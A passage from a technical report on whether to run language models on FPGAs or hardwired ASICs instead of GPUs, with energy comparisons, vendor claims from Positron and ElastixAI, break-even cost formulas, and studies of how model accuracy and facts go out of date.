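Running Llama 2 7B on an AMD U280 FPGA, the FlightLLM system took about 21.5 ms per output token, similar to NVIDIA's A100. But according to *HyCoInfer* (2026), it took nearly 30 times as long as the A100 to produce the first token. If the A100 began its answer after 0.1 seconds, the FPGA would begin after almost 3 seconds. The FPGA is slower here because reading the prompt involves a lot of arithmetic that a GPU can do in parallel, and the FPGA has far fewer arithmetic circuits.

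Several recent designs therefore combine GPUs and FPGAs. *HyCoInfer* uses GPUs to read the prompt and FPGAs to generate the answer. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) uses the FPGA for the steps that find and fetch stored information. On most tasks, a GPU system used 1.07 to 1.65 times as much energy as its combined system. The ratio was 4.66 on one task, in which the model maintains its own memory of a long text.

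That last task is mostly ordinary language-model inference, and the FPGA's speed advantage on it shrank as the batch grew. On some tasks where the system searches stored data, the advantage increased, because batching made the GPU's arithmetic more efficient but did little for the search. An FPGA can therefore still be useful on a busy server if it does the work that GPUs handle badly.

### How large is the saving over a GPU?

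Published FPGA designs usually use less energy than GPUs when serving one user, but how much less depends heavily on the GPU used for comparison and how well its software is set up.

Running Llama 2 7B on an FPGA, FlightLLM was 6 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's V100S, an old GPU. *LUT-LLM* reports a more recent comparison in which AMD's V80 FPGA, running Qwen3-1.7B, was 1.10 to 3.29 times as fast as GPUs and 3.05 to 6.60 times as energy-efficient. According to the paper, better GPU software has reduced FPGAs' lead.

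The largest recent energy saving comes from *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), which runs a specially designed language model on an FPGA and on an RTX 5090, a desktop GPU.

| | FPGA | RTX 5090 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens per second | 643 | 407 |
| Energy per output token | 44 mJ | 403 mJ |
| Energy per output token, including reading the prompt | 55 mJ | 405 mJ |

The FPGA used whole-number arithmetic, while the GPU used 32-bit numbers, which take more energy to move and multiply. According to the paper, this was the GPU's fastest setting but not its most efficient one. The energy figures came from each card's own sensor, and the sensors were not calibrated against each other. The prompt was only 32 tokens long, so the test avoided the FPGA's main weakness. I therefore expect a fairer comparison to show much less than a ninefold energy saving.

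Some results are even less useful for comparing FPGAs with GPUs. *SpeedLLM* (2025) ran a model with only 15 million weights, and its optimised FPGA design was 1.18 times as energy-efficient as its own unoptimised one. It also gives approximate prices of $8,000 for a U280 FPGA, $12,000 for a V100S GPU and $17,000 for an A100 GPU, so choosing an FPGA for a single-user system may save money on the purchase as well as on electricity.

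### Positron's FPGA server and its planned ASIC

The American start-up Positron sells a server called Atlas, which runs language models on eight accelerator cards. The cards use Agilex 7 M-series FPGAs, according to Peddie, in *Positron jumps up to the big-league investment circle*. CNA's *AI chip startup Positron's valuation skyrockets in latest funding round* reported in September 2026 that Positron is installing more than 50 racks of this hardware at Oracle's cloud service. Language models are therefore running on FPGAs commercially, although on a small scale compared with GPUs.

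Positron's main claim is that Atlas uses its memory bandwidth better than GPUs do. In an announcement in Semiconductor Digest, co-founder Thomas Sohmers says that Atlas achieves over 93% of its maximum memory bandwidth, while GPU systems typically achieve 10 to 30%. The B300 measurements earlier in this report partly support his figure for GPUs. With Qwen3-1.7B and one user, the GPU used about a quarter of its bandwidth, but with Llama 3.1 8B it used about half.

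Positron's speed comparisons are less convincing. The company reports that Atlas generates 280 tokens per second for each user with Llama 3.1 8B and draws 2,000 watts, while a server with eight H200 GPUs generates 180 and draws 5,900 watts. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody outside the company has verified these results. NVIDIA's figure for the H200 on the same model, about 230 tokens per second, is higher than Positron's figure for a server with eight of them. The two tests may have used different settings, but the GPU server could probably run faster than it did in Positron's test.

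Positron's *Software & Systems Overview* compares Atlas with NVIDIA's older DGX H100 server on Llama 2 70B with eight simultaneous users. It reports 151.9 tokens per second per user on Atlas and 46.8 on the DGX H100.

Memory bandwidth is a useful check on the Atlas figure. Each FPGA can read 820 GB per second from its fast memory, according to Intel, so eight can read 6.56 TB per second. At 16 bits per weight, the model occupies 140 GB, and reading all of it for each token limits each user to about 47 tokens per second. Atlas could reach 151.9 only by storing the weights in about 5 bits or fewer, or by producing more than one token each time it reads them. It's unclear from the comparison whether the GPUs used the same methods. If they didn't, the FPGA hardware may account for only part of the lead.

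One customer, the trading firm Jump Trading, found that Positron's Atlas responded about three times as fast as a comparable H100 system on the firm's own workloads. Jump later co-led a funding round for Positron, so it is not a neutral source, but the investment suggests that the test persuaded the firm.

Positron now plans to replace the FPGA with an ASIC called Asimov. *Positron's Asimov puts memory first* (Peddie, 2026) reports specifications that make it possible to estimate what the move would gain.

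| | One Atlas card (FPGA) | Asimov (planned ASIC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable memory bandwidth | About 0.76 TB per second | 2.76 TB per second |
| Power | 150 to 200 W | About 400 W |
| Bandwidth per watt | 3.8 to 5.1 GB per second | 6.9 GB per second |
| Main memory type | High-bandwidth memory | LPDDR5X, the kind in smartphones |

By this measure, the ASIC would be 1.4 to 1.8 times as efficient as the FPGA. That is far less than Kuon and Rose's 14-fold gap, probably because generating tokens relies heavily on external memory, which uses energy whichever chip reads it. The change in memory type also affects the comparison. Asimov should gain more on tasks that need a lot of arithmetic, such as reading long prompts or serving many users.

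Positron claims that its Asimov chip will produce five times as many tokens per watt as NVIDIA's forthcoming Rubin GPU. Positron's performance figures come from simulations, and the chip is not yet in production (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*).

The ASIC is also taking longer and costing more. Positron expected Asimov in 2026 but now aims to start production in the second half of 2027. The company had spent about $38 million in total by its February 2026 funding round. In September it raised $875 million, partly to finish designing the chip.

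### When the trade is worth it

The start-up ElastixAI makes the strongest case for staying with FPGAs. Its chief executive, Mohammad Rastegari, says a custom chip takes more than three years to go from design to production (James, 2026, *ElastixAI Emerges From Stealth With FPGA Approach to Gen AI Supercomputing*). He also says several companies had to redesign their chips when mixture-of-experts models became popular, while an FPGA company could have changed its configuration file.

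This is a good argument against an ASIC with a fixed architecture, but a weaker one against a GPU, which can run new architectures straight away. On an FPGA, engineers may first have to design new circuits, run the design software for hours and check that the result is fast enough. ElastixAI and Positron try to hide this work from customers by accepting requests in the same format as common GPU services, but their own engineers still have to do it.

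Reconfiguring an FPGA also can't add memory or bandwidth. Rastegari says the speed users need has risen from about 20 tokens per second for voice conversations to 200 for models that reason before answering. A new circuit can help an FPGA use its memory better, but Atlas already uses 93% of its bandwidth, so most further gains would have to come from smaller models, fewer bits per weight or new hardware.

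ElastixAI claims that its system costs 10 to 50 times less than NVIDIA's B200, depending on how fast each user's answer has to be. It says that FPGA manufacturers and data-centre operators have validated its figures, but these companies are its business partners. The range is also so wide that it is hard to estimate the saving for any particular service.

An ASIC can also include some programmable parts. Asimov will have loadable weights, as well as ordinary processor cores for operations that its specialised circuits can't do efficiently. Positron calls these cores a "programmable escape hatch". These features weaken the case for an FPGA once a company expects to sell enough chips to pay for the ASIC's design, which the next section calculates.

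An FPGA is most attractive for equipment that a company makes in small numbers and may need to redesign, especially if the equipment has to respond within microseconds. A long service life can be another reason to choose one. Intel promotes FPGAs for medical, industrial and aerospace equipment partly because of their longevity. A hospital scanner might stay in use through several generations of image-recognition networks, and its manufacturer could install each new network that fits on the chip without replacing the electronics.

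The smart speaker from the first section is a poor candidate for an FPGA. Its manufacturer sells millions of units, nobody would notice a delay of a few milliseconds, and a cheap processor can load the weights for a new wake phrase just as well.

Companies can also use an FPGA as a step towards an ASIC. Positron plans to release each major design on FPGAs first, so that customers can run real work on it and report problems before the company pays for the ASIC. ElastixAI has not committed to making an ASIC, and Rastegari says the decision will depend on how quickly machine learning is still changing.

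## When does a fixed chip pay for itself?

A company that orders an ASIC pays for the design and the photomasks before it has a single chip. This one-time cost is the same for ten chips as for ten million, and the company recovers it through cheaper tokens. In the simplest calculation, the chip pays for itself if:

yearly volume × saving per token × useful life > one-time cost

*Chiplet Cloud* (2023), a proposal for a language-model ASIC, applied this rule to ChatGPT. It put the one-time cost of a 7-nanometre chip at about $35 million, including masks, design software, licences, packaging, server design and labour. Running ChatGPT on GPUs cost about $255 million a year, according to an estimate the paper cites. To recover $35 million within a year, the ASIC would have to cut that bill to $220 million, reducing the cost per token by a factor of 1.16. (*Chiplet Cloud* gives 1.14.) If the one-time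 cost were $100 million, recovering it within a year would take a factor of 1.65.

Peng (2025), in *Methodologies and Architectures for AI Inference Hardware*, repeats the argument with the same cost estimate. The argument works best for a chip that accepts new weights, because the whole service can keep using the chip as the models change. A hardwired chip must earn back its cost from requests for one model. The rule also assumes that the saving per token stays the same throughout the chip's life, which is unlikely while GPUs and models keep improving.

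### What a set of masks costs

A full set of masks for one 5-nanometre chip costs around $30 million, according to *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. Hardwiring GPT-oss 120B in the obvious way would take more than 200 chips with different patterns, so the masks alone would cost over $6 billion.

Putting the weights in the wiring reduces this to 16 chips, but 16 full sets of masks would still cost $480 million. The rest of the saving comes from sharing masks. The paper's figures imply that the 60 shared masks cost about $27.7 million and that the ten masks specific to each chip cost about $2.3 million per chip. The total is $27.7 million + 16 × $2.3 million, or about $65 million. The shared masks are more expensive partly because they include masks for extreme-ultraviolet light, which cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones.

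In the first version of the paper, the whole project costs $184 million. Masks make up only about a third of that, and wafers, testing, packaging, licensed designs, tools and services make up the rest.

A re-spin with new weights would cost $44.3 million, of which $36.9 million is for masks. The rest is for wafers, testing and packaging, so the estimate seems to assume that turning a new model into wiring takes almost no engineering work. That is optimistic, since the paper still lists an automatic tool for this job as future work.

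Smaller models cost less to hardwire. The paper estimates $38 million for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, compared with $353 million for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Bajic says Taalas spent $30 million on its first product, which also contains an 8-billion-weight Llama. The two Llama chips use different methods and manufacturing processes, but their costs suggest that hardwiring a small model takes tens of millions of dollars.

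### When the alternative keeps getting cheaper

Suppose the cost per token of the same capability falls by a factor of k each year on programmable hardware but stays constant on the fixed chip. Let cp be the initial cost per token on programmable hardware, cf the cost per token on the fixed chip, and V the yearly volume. Both costs include buying and running the hardware, but cf excludes the one-time cost.

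With g = ln k, the programmable cost after t years is cp × e^(−gt). The fixed chip's advantage ends when this has fallen to cf:

t* = ln(cp ÷ cf) ÷ g

total saving = V × [(cp − cf) ÷ g − cf × t*]

The first term in the brackets is the cost per unit of yearly volume on programmable hardware up to t*, and the second is the same cost on the fixed chip. The chip pays for itself if the total saving exceeds the one-time cost.

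The worked figures from here on are this report's own arithmetic, not published forecasts. Take a company that spends $100 million a year on GPUs for one capability, a fixed chip that is ten times cheaper per token, and k = 5:

- the advantage lasts 2.303 ÷ 1.609 = 1.43 years
- the GPUs would have cost $55.9 million over that time
- the fixed chip costs $14.3 million
- the saving is $41.6 million, or about 42% of one year's GPU bill

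The simple rule would have given $129 million for the same 1.43 years, about three times too much.

A delay greatly reduces the total saving, because the largest savings come first. If the chips arrive after six months, GPUs are already 2.2 times cheaper, and the saving falls from 42% of a year's bill to about 12%.

Making the chip more efficient helps little. Even a chip that cost nothing to run could save only 62% of a year's bill, because that is the company's total future GPU spending on this capability if its volume stays constant. A chip with a thousandfold advantage that arrived in six months would save 27%, so the tenfold chip would be the better choice if it were available now.

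Growing demand increases the savings. If the company's volume doubled every year, the tenfold chip would save 55% of the first year's bill instead of 42%, though its advantage would still end after 1.43 years.

The company can keep using its chips after that point, since it has already paid for them, until their electricity and upkeep alone cost more than buying the same capability elsewhere. But it should not count on those extra years to justify the order, because it saves very little per token by then.

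A chip with a small advantage must pay for itself quickly. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) compares specialised servers for sixteen users with a node of eight GPUs. The servers cost about $224,000 and produce a million tokens for about $12, while the node costs about $350,000 and produces a million tokens for $21. At k = 5, the servers' cost advantage per token would last about four months.

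### How fast do prices fall?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues provide the best evidence for k in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged per token, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

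Other estimates vary widely. Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI found that token prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures:

- They measured the cost of completing a benchmark, not the price of a token. If a new model's tokens are ten times cheaper but it writes five times as many of them, the user's bill only halves.
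- Their data start in April 2024, so they leave out the first year or so of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.
- They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first reason makes the lower estimate more useful here, since a company pays for finished work.

The rate also depends on how capable the model is. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the cost of matching the strongest group of models fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the weakest group. The table shows what these rates mean for a chip with a tenfold advantage. Each saving is a share of one year's GPU bill at the starting price.

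| k | What it represents | Advantage lasts | Saving if chips are ready at once | After 6 months | After 19 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 | Weakest models on GPQA-Diamond | 4.3 years | 126% | 87% | 35% |
| 3 | Better algorithms alone | 2.1 years | 61% | 27% | 2% |
| 5 | Low end of the main estimate | 1.4 years | 42% | 12% | None |
| 10 | High end of the main estimate | 1.0 years | 29% | 4% | None |
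| 31 | Strongest models on GPQA-Diamond | 0.7 years | 20% | 1% | None |

On this evidence, a small, unremarkable model is therefore a much better candidate for hardwiring than a frontier model. A frontier model may cost far more to run, but a chip built for it would have only months to pay for itself.

Part of the fall in price matters only to companies that buy tokens from a provider. Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall into better algorithms, better hardware and stronger competition. They estimate that better algorithms alone lower the price about threefold a year, based on models that anyone can run and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Competition lowers what customers pay, but not the cost of running a company's own GPUs. A company that serves its own models should therefore use a lower k than one that buys tokens.

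A fixed-architecture chip can also benefit from algorithmic gains, because its owner can load better weights. If k is 5 and all of the threefold algorithmic improvement reaches the chip, its tenfold advantage lasts 4.5 years instead of 1.43. The total saving rises to 53% of a year's bill. After a six-month delay, the saving is 23%, nearly twice what the hardwired chip would save after the same delay. This is the most favourable case, since some improvements, such as mixture-of-experts models, need a new architecture.

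### Two months or nineteen

At k = 5, a tenfold chip would save 29% of a year's bill if conversion took two months, as Bajic claims it does at Taalas. That claim therefore matters a great deal to the company's business.

Taalas has taken longer so far. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Taalas unveiled the HC1 19 months later, in February 2026. At k = 5, the cost of running an equally good model on GPUs would have fallen almost 13-fold in that time, enough to cancel a tenfold advantage before the first customer could use the chip. At k = 1.7, it would have fallen only 2.3-fold. The slower rate is probably more accurate for a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B.

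Taalas was also developing the underlying chip during the 19 months, so that period is not a fair measure of how long a re-spin takes. The time needed to put a second model on the same chip design would be a fairer measure.

OpenAI's first chip took a similar time. Engineers began designing Jalapeño, an ASIC for running language models, in mid-2024 and sent it to the factory about 16 months later, in November 2025. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, calls this unusually fast for a first chip. At k = 5, GPU costs fall about 8.5-fold in 16 months. Designers therefore have to compare a new chip with the GPUs and models that will exist when it is ready.

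However, some customers don't switch to the cheapest equivalent model. A business that has tested its prompts and software with one model may keep it for years, because changing models means testing them again. The Hardwired-Neurons paper gives three years as the typical life of a production model, with GPT-4 as the example.

For these customers, k should measure how fast the cost of running exactly the same model falls. In SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*, running GPT-oss 120B at 117 tokens per second for each user costs $0.124 per million tokens on NVIDIA's H100 and $0.027 on the newer GB200, at July 2026 prices. At 166 tokens per second, the costs are $0.236 and $0.031. NVIDIA announced these generations two years apart, so k would be between 2 and 3. Part of the drop in cost may be a one-off gain, because the GB200 can calculate directly with the model's 4-bit numbers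 and the H100 can't.

Demand for an old model can also fall. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of any given level of performance fell. Many customers evidently prefer a better model to a cheaper one. When customers switch to a better model, their usage no longer helps pay for the old model's chip, however cheap that chip is to run.

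### Testing the Hardwired-Neurons estimate

The first version of the Hardwired-Neurons paper compares the three-year cost of eight hardwired systems with that of 10,000 H100s.

| | Eight hardwired systems | 10,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output, tokens per second | 2.0 million | 0.45 million |
| One-time cost, or purchase of GPUs | $184 million | $300 million |
| Servers, networking and buildings | $2 million | $185 million |
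| Electricity | $0.2 million | $45 million |
| **Total without new weights** | **$186 million** | **$530 million** |
| Two re-spins | $89 million | None |
| **Total with yearly updates** | **$275 million** | **$530 million** |

After adjusting for output, this gives the 8.57-fold advantage in tokens per dollar mentioned earlier, or 12.65-fold without updates.

Almost the whole result depends on the claim that an H100 produces 45 tokens per second. That figure looked too low in an earlier section, and published measurements confirm that it is. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) reports that one H200 produces 190 tokens per second with a single request and 480 with four requests. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but faster memory, which can explain only a small part of the gap.

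SemiAnalysis puts the H100's costs at $1.17 per GPU-hour and $0.124 per million tokens, which implies about 2,600 tokens per second. Half of these are prompt tokens, so the GPU produces about 1,300 output tokens per second, 29 times the paper's figure. When each user gets 216 tokens per second, the GPU can serve fewer people at once, and its total output falls to about 370 tokens per second.

If each H100 produced 1,300 tokens per second, the hardwired systems would produce 0.3 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100s, counting the cost of yearly updates. At 370 tokens per second, the two would be about equal. The H100s might do better than this, because the paper assumes each one costs $53,000 over three years, while $1.17 an hour comes to about $31,000.

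The paper's abstract, revised in January 2026, now puts the one-time cost at $59 million to $124 million and the advantage over OpenAI-scale H100 clusters at 41.7 to 80.4 times. It still gives the system's speed as 5,555 times that of an H100, so the paper apparently still assumes 45 tokens per second for the H100. Correcting that figure would reduce the advantage to 1.4 to 2.8 times at 117 tokens per second per user, and to about 5 to 10 times at 216. A GB200 would have the advantage over the system at the lower speed and be roughly even with it at the higher one.

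A hardwired system would also give each user about 1,157 tokens per second, far more than either GPU in this comparison would. If customers will pay extra for that speed, comparing only cost per token understates the system's value.

Low demand is a bigger problem than the comparison with GPUs. The first version assumes that a company builds only one hardwired system, because one could meet the demand for a high-volume service. That system would produce about 7.9 trillion tokens a year if it ran constantly. The same output on H100s would cost about $2 million a year at the lower speed and $7 million at the higher one, so no company would spend $184 million to avoid that cost.

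More systems would spread the cost, since each additional one is cheap, but the company would need enough requests to fill them. The next table gives the yearly GPU bill for a single model at which a hardwired chip breaks even. It assumes k = 5 and that the chips cost nothing to make or run after the one-time payment, which favours the chip.

| One-time cost | GPU bill needed if chips are ready at once | After 6 months |
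| --- | --- | --- |
| $6 billion, with no shared masks | $9.7 billion | $21.6 billion |
| $184 million, first version | $296 million | $662 million |
| $59 million to $124 million, revised version | $96 million to $199 million | $214 million to $444 million |
| $44.3 million, re-spin | $71 million | $159 million |

The $255 million bill that *Chiplet Cloud* used for ChatGPT would not have covered the first version, even with no delay, but it would comfortably have covered a re-spin. If a new model replaced the old one every year, the GPU bill would have to be about $89 million for each re-spin to earn back its cost within twelve months.

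This suggests that a company's first hardwired model is likely to lose money, and that the business depends on selling several later models built on the shared layers. Those layers are useful only as long as new models keep the same shape.

### The value of waiting

A company rarely knows k in advance. If it orders a hardwired chip and prices then fall quickly, it can't recover the one-time cost. If it waits, it loses some savings but can drop the project if prices fall quickly. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open *option value*.

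Suppose a company spends $40 million a year on GPUs and can hardwire its model for $30 million, with a tenfold advantage. The company thinks k is equally likely to be 1.7 or 10, and will learn which in six months. For simplicity, the chips arrive as soon as the company orders them.

| | k = 1.7 | k = 10 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order now | Gain of $20.5 million | Loss of $18.4 million | Gain of $1.1 million |
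| Wait, and order only if k = 1.7 | Gain of $4.9 million | No gain or loss | Gain of $2.5 million |

Waiting is better than ordering now because it avoids the loss, even though ordering now makes a profit on average and so passes the break-even rule. If the bill were larger, at $50 million a year, ordering now would be better. It would earn $8.8 million on average, compared with $6.8 million for waiting, because six months of lost savings would cost more than the risk.

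A company can also buy a more flexible chip. Peng simulated this for the Chiplet Cloud design, which keeps the weights in rewritable memory on the chip. In the simulation, a chip optimised for one model could run other models at 1.1 to 1.5 times the cost per token of chips made for them. Designing the chip for several models raised the cost per token by 16% on average.

In the earlier example with a tenfold advantage and k = 5, a 16% higher cost per token would reduce the saving only from 42% to 39% of a year's bill. That is a low price for being able to change models. To justify giving up that ability, a hardwired design would need a much larger cost advantage over a loadable chip, not just over a GPU.

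### Where fixing has paid

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case of fixed chips winning. Miners compete to find a number for which a function called SHA-256 gives a suitable result. From 2013, ASICs that could compute only this function displaced GPUs. Bitcoin's rules specify the function exactly, and changing it would need broad agreement among users, including miners whose machines would become worthless. SHA-256 is therefore unlikely to be replaced next year, whereas a laboratory could well release a better language model in that time.

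Individual mining machines still go out of date quickly because newer ASICs calculate the same function with less electricity. Even when the task is stable, a fixed chip can lose its value once competitors have a better one.

Video coding is similarly stable. Google designed its own chips to compress YouTube videos in the H.264 and VP9 formats. Standards bodies published H.264 in 2003, and devices everywhere must be able to read it, so an encoding circuit stays useful even after better formats appear. The volume of video is enormous, and the potential energy saving is large. Hameed and colleagues found that a general-purpose chip used 500 times as much energy as an H.264 ASIC.

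In the formula, both tasks have a low k. The cost of doing them on programmable hardware falls only as fast as chips improve, because no one can replace either task with an easier one that gives the same result. An easier calculation can replace an AI model, because customers care about the quality of the answer, not how it was calculated.

An AI chip can lose its purpose even if its designers tried to keep it flexible. Peng's dissertation describes iFPNA, a prototype that ran the three main kinds of neural network of its day. To avoid the fixed data paths of earlier chips, its designers gave it four ways of moving data and arithmetic units that could work with 4 to 16 bits. They also included circuits for the special steps in convolutional and recurrent networks. Transformers then took over much of the work those networks did. The functions that Peng lists for the chip don't include attention,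 and the dissertation presents iFPNA as groundwork from an earlier period of AI. Because iFPNA was only a prototype, the change left no one with unsold chips. In a commercial example, ElastixAI's chief executive blames mixture-of-experts models for chip redesigns.

### How chips influence the next model

The calculations so far treat k as independent of the chips themselves, but widely used chips can affect it. Sara Hooker argues in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. The success of AlexNet and the transformer on GPUs, described in the first section, fits this pattern.

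If millions of chips had circuits for one architecture, a laboratory would have a strong reason to use that architecture for its next model, because customers could run the model cheaply immediately. The chips would then stay useful for longer than the break-even formula predicts. But a better architecture might look expensive simply because nobody had built a chip for it, and researchers would have less reason to try it.

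The Hardwired-Neurons paper supports this kind of standardisation, arguing that the industry can settle on one language model as a common base because competition between models is moving from capability to efficiency. Price evidence currently suggests otherwise, since customers would have little reason to pay 3 to 18 times more each year to run the best models if last year's were good enough.

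## Which capabilities are stable enough to fix?

Even a hardwired chip that is cheap to run can be a mistake if its job changes. Cost aside, a capability is stable enough to build into hardware if a model that does it well today will still do it well at the end of the chip's life, which could be ten years away for a chip in a smart speaker.

### Four tests

Four questions help to judge this in advance:

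- **Inputs:** Will the inputs change slowly compared with the chip's life?
- **Answers:** Do people agree on the correct output, and will they still agree later?
- **Interface:** Will the rest of the system keep exchanging data with the model in the same form?
- **Errors:** Can a part of the system that the owner can update catch the model's mistakes?

Inputs and correct answers need separate tests because either can change without the other. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* gives examples from hospitals. If patients are older on average, a model receives scans unlike those it was trained on, but the same signs still indicate the same disease. If radiologists revise which signs indicate the disease, the correct answer changes even for a scan the model has already processed. A model with broad enough training might handle the older patients'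 scans, but it can't apply the new definition unless the definition is part of its input.

A model can also become useless when its input format changes, even if its answers would still be correct for the old format. If a manufacturer's next speaker has a microphone that samples sound at a different rate, the old detector can't process the input correctly. The interface test is the easiest to pass on purpose, since the manufacturer can choose a format and keep to it.

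The errors test matters because the other three are predictions, and anyone who predicts ten years ahead will get something wrong. But the updatable part can correct only the mistakes that reach it. In a smart speaker, for example, a small hardwired detector might wake a larger model, which checks the same second of sound and puts the speaker back to sleep if nobody said the wake phrase. The larger model can correct false alarms but not missed phrases, because the detector never passes those on. A designer should therefore set a fixed filter to let through too much rather than too little.

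### How deployed models lose accuracy

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how accuracy changes as models age. They used four standard kinds of model, from linear regression to a small neural network, to predict the weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices from 32 datasets. For each of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, they ran 20,000 trials, training the model on one year of data and testing it on later data. Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the pairings, even though the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes.

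The 91% figure does not show how much accuracy a typical model lost, and predicting a share price is a much less settled task than recognising a phrase. The differences between models are more useful to a chip designer. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then got sharply worse, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. Slowly changing inputs therefore don't guarantee that a model will stay accurate. Before ordering masks, the designer should train the particular model on old data and test it on newer data.

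That trial should cover several whole years. Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in models' errors even where the records showed no seasonal pattern. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found that language models fine-tuned on a single month of text did relatively well on the same month of other years. A model can therefore look worse six months after training than after twelve.

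The same paper found that accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each year at every model size it tested. The decline was clearer on some tasks, such as identifying political affiliation, than on others. In medicine, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that followed four models for two and a half years. They stayed effective for more than a year after training and then gradually declined. That may be acceptable for software that is updated yearly, but a hospital scanner can stay in use much longer.

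### When facts go out of date

Language models also contain facts, and these can go out of date even when the model's skills do not. In *RealFactBench* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o judged claims from before 2024 with 70.07% accuracy and claims from 2025 with 48.74%. Some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the claims were.

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured the decline over a longer period. They generated 31,510 questions, such as what a new phone would cost, from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024, and asked models to predict the answers. Over the five years, accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent news articles improved their accuracy, but it still declined over time. This weakens the case for keeping a hardwired model current with documents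 alone, although predicting the news is harder than reading a mortgage rate from a file.

Search can also fail because the model doesn't detect that a question depends on the date, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025). The model might give health advice based on outdated medicine without looking anything up.

Outdated answers don't sound unsure, either. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 3,511 questions about positions and property that change hands, such as who leads a government or owns a company. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, for example, Llama 2 named Wolf, although Shapiro had replaced him. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty or error scored 0.49 to 0.57 at detecting which facts had changed since training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers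 scored 0.83 to 0.95.

The researchers also gave the same questions to pairs of models with different training dates. The classifier nearly always gave the higher score to the model whose training had ended before the fact changed, so it was detecting the model's knowledge rather than the question's wording.

This could help a hardwired model pass the errors test. The chip could send one layer's internal numbers to an ordinary processor, which would run the classifier and look up the answer whenever a fact seemed out of date. Elbadry and colleagues report that this kind of trigger achieves similar accuracy with fewer searches. But the designer would have to build the connection between that layer and the processor into the chip from the start.

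Some knowledge ages much more slowly than other knowledge. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 114 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, one after another. Mixing in older text improved the models' predictions about mathematics and NumPy, a well-established programming library, but made them worse at questions from the programming site StackOverflow and at documentation for PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. A hardwired mathematics tutor should therefore stay useful longer than a hardwired programming assistant.

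An owner who can load new weights doesn't have to train a model from scratch to keep it current. Li and colleagues used 2.6 times less computation than retraining every two years and got nearly the same results. In an earlier, smaller test, *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) trained a model only on the parts of Wikipedia that had changed. It did at least as well as one trained on the whole encyclopedia, with a twelfth of the computation. But *Carpe Diem* (2023) found that models updated in this general way lost old knowledge, kept some outdated facts and failed to absorb some new ones, so the owner still has to check that each update worked.

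### Keeping the core and retraining the rest

A designer can also hardwire a general model as a core and put small, changeable parts on top. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested one frozen language model, RoBERTa, as the core for both sorting scientific papers into seven subjects and predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They trained only the networks that took RoBERTa's output as input.

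The RoBERTa core had already learned to distinguish the subjects, so it was almost sufficient for sorting papers. Every kind of network added on top of it scored between about 97.2% and 98.1%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points on papers from later years.

For star ratings, the design of the added network made a large difference. The best network used RoBERTa's output for every word in order and had a squared error of 0.680, compared with about 0.761 for networks that used only the average of those outputs. A chip that sends out its core's full output, rather than a short summary, therefore leaves more room for later improvement.

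Holzinger and Colletti also tested how the accuracy of such systems changes over time, using 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013. The models learned to classify students as male or female from portraits up to a certain year, then classified later ones. The best image networks trained entirely on these portraits reached 92.8% accuracy but lost nearly 14 percentage points on later years. Systems with a frozen general-purpose core and one trained layer started with lower accuracy and lost 7.9 to 10.4 points.

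A frozen core can age more slowly and still be the worse choice. On the reviews, frozen cores with only a small added part started with errors of at least 0.806, and those errors rose by at least 0.043, so none could have averaged below about 0.849 on later reviews. The networks that read every word in order aged fastest but averaged an error of about 0.824. Over the longest gaps, however, the models that had started with the lowest errors ended up among the least accurate. The choice of model therefore depends partly on how long the chip is expected to last.

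A core that is stable on one task may not be stable on another. DeBERTa-v3 had the steadiest results on reviews, but on scientific papers it lost 6.5 points, about twice as much as most of the others.

The portrait test also overstates how well frozen cores handle later data. Their makers had trained them on modern image collections, so a system given portraits only up to 1950 already contained some information about how people looked decades later. A core hardwired today won't have that advantage when it has to process data from 2035.

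Exstill does not rely on a frozen core, since each of its four jobs has a complete set of weights.

### The comparison with evolution

Animals also combine inherited structure with learning. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated creatures with 20 connections in their brains. A gene could set each connection correctly, set it wrongly or leave it open to trial and error, and only one combination helped a creature reproduce. Over generations, correct settings spread and wrong ones disappeared. Many connections stayed open to learning because creatures found the last few settings so quickly that inheriting them gave little advantage. The correct combination never changed in this simulation. If it had, the inherited settings would have become a handicap.

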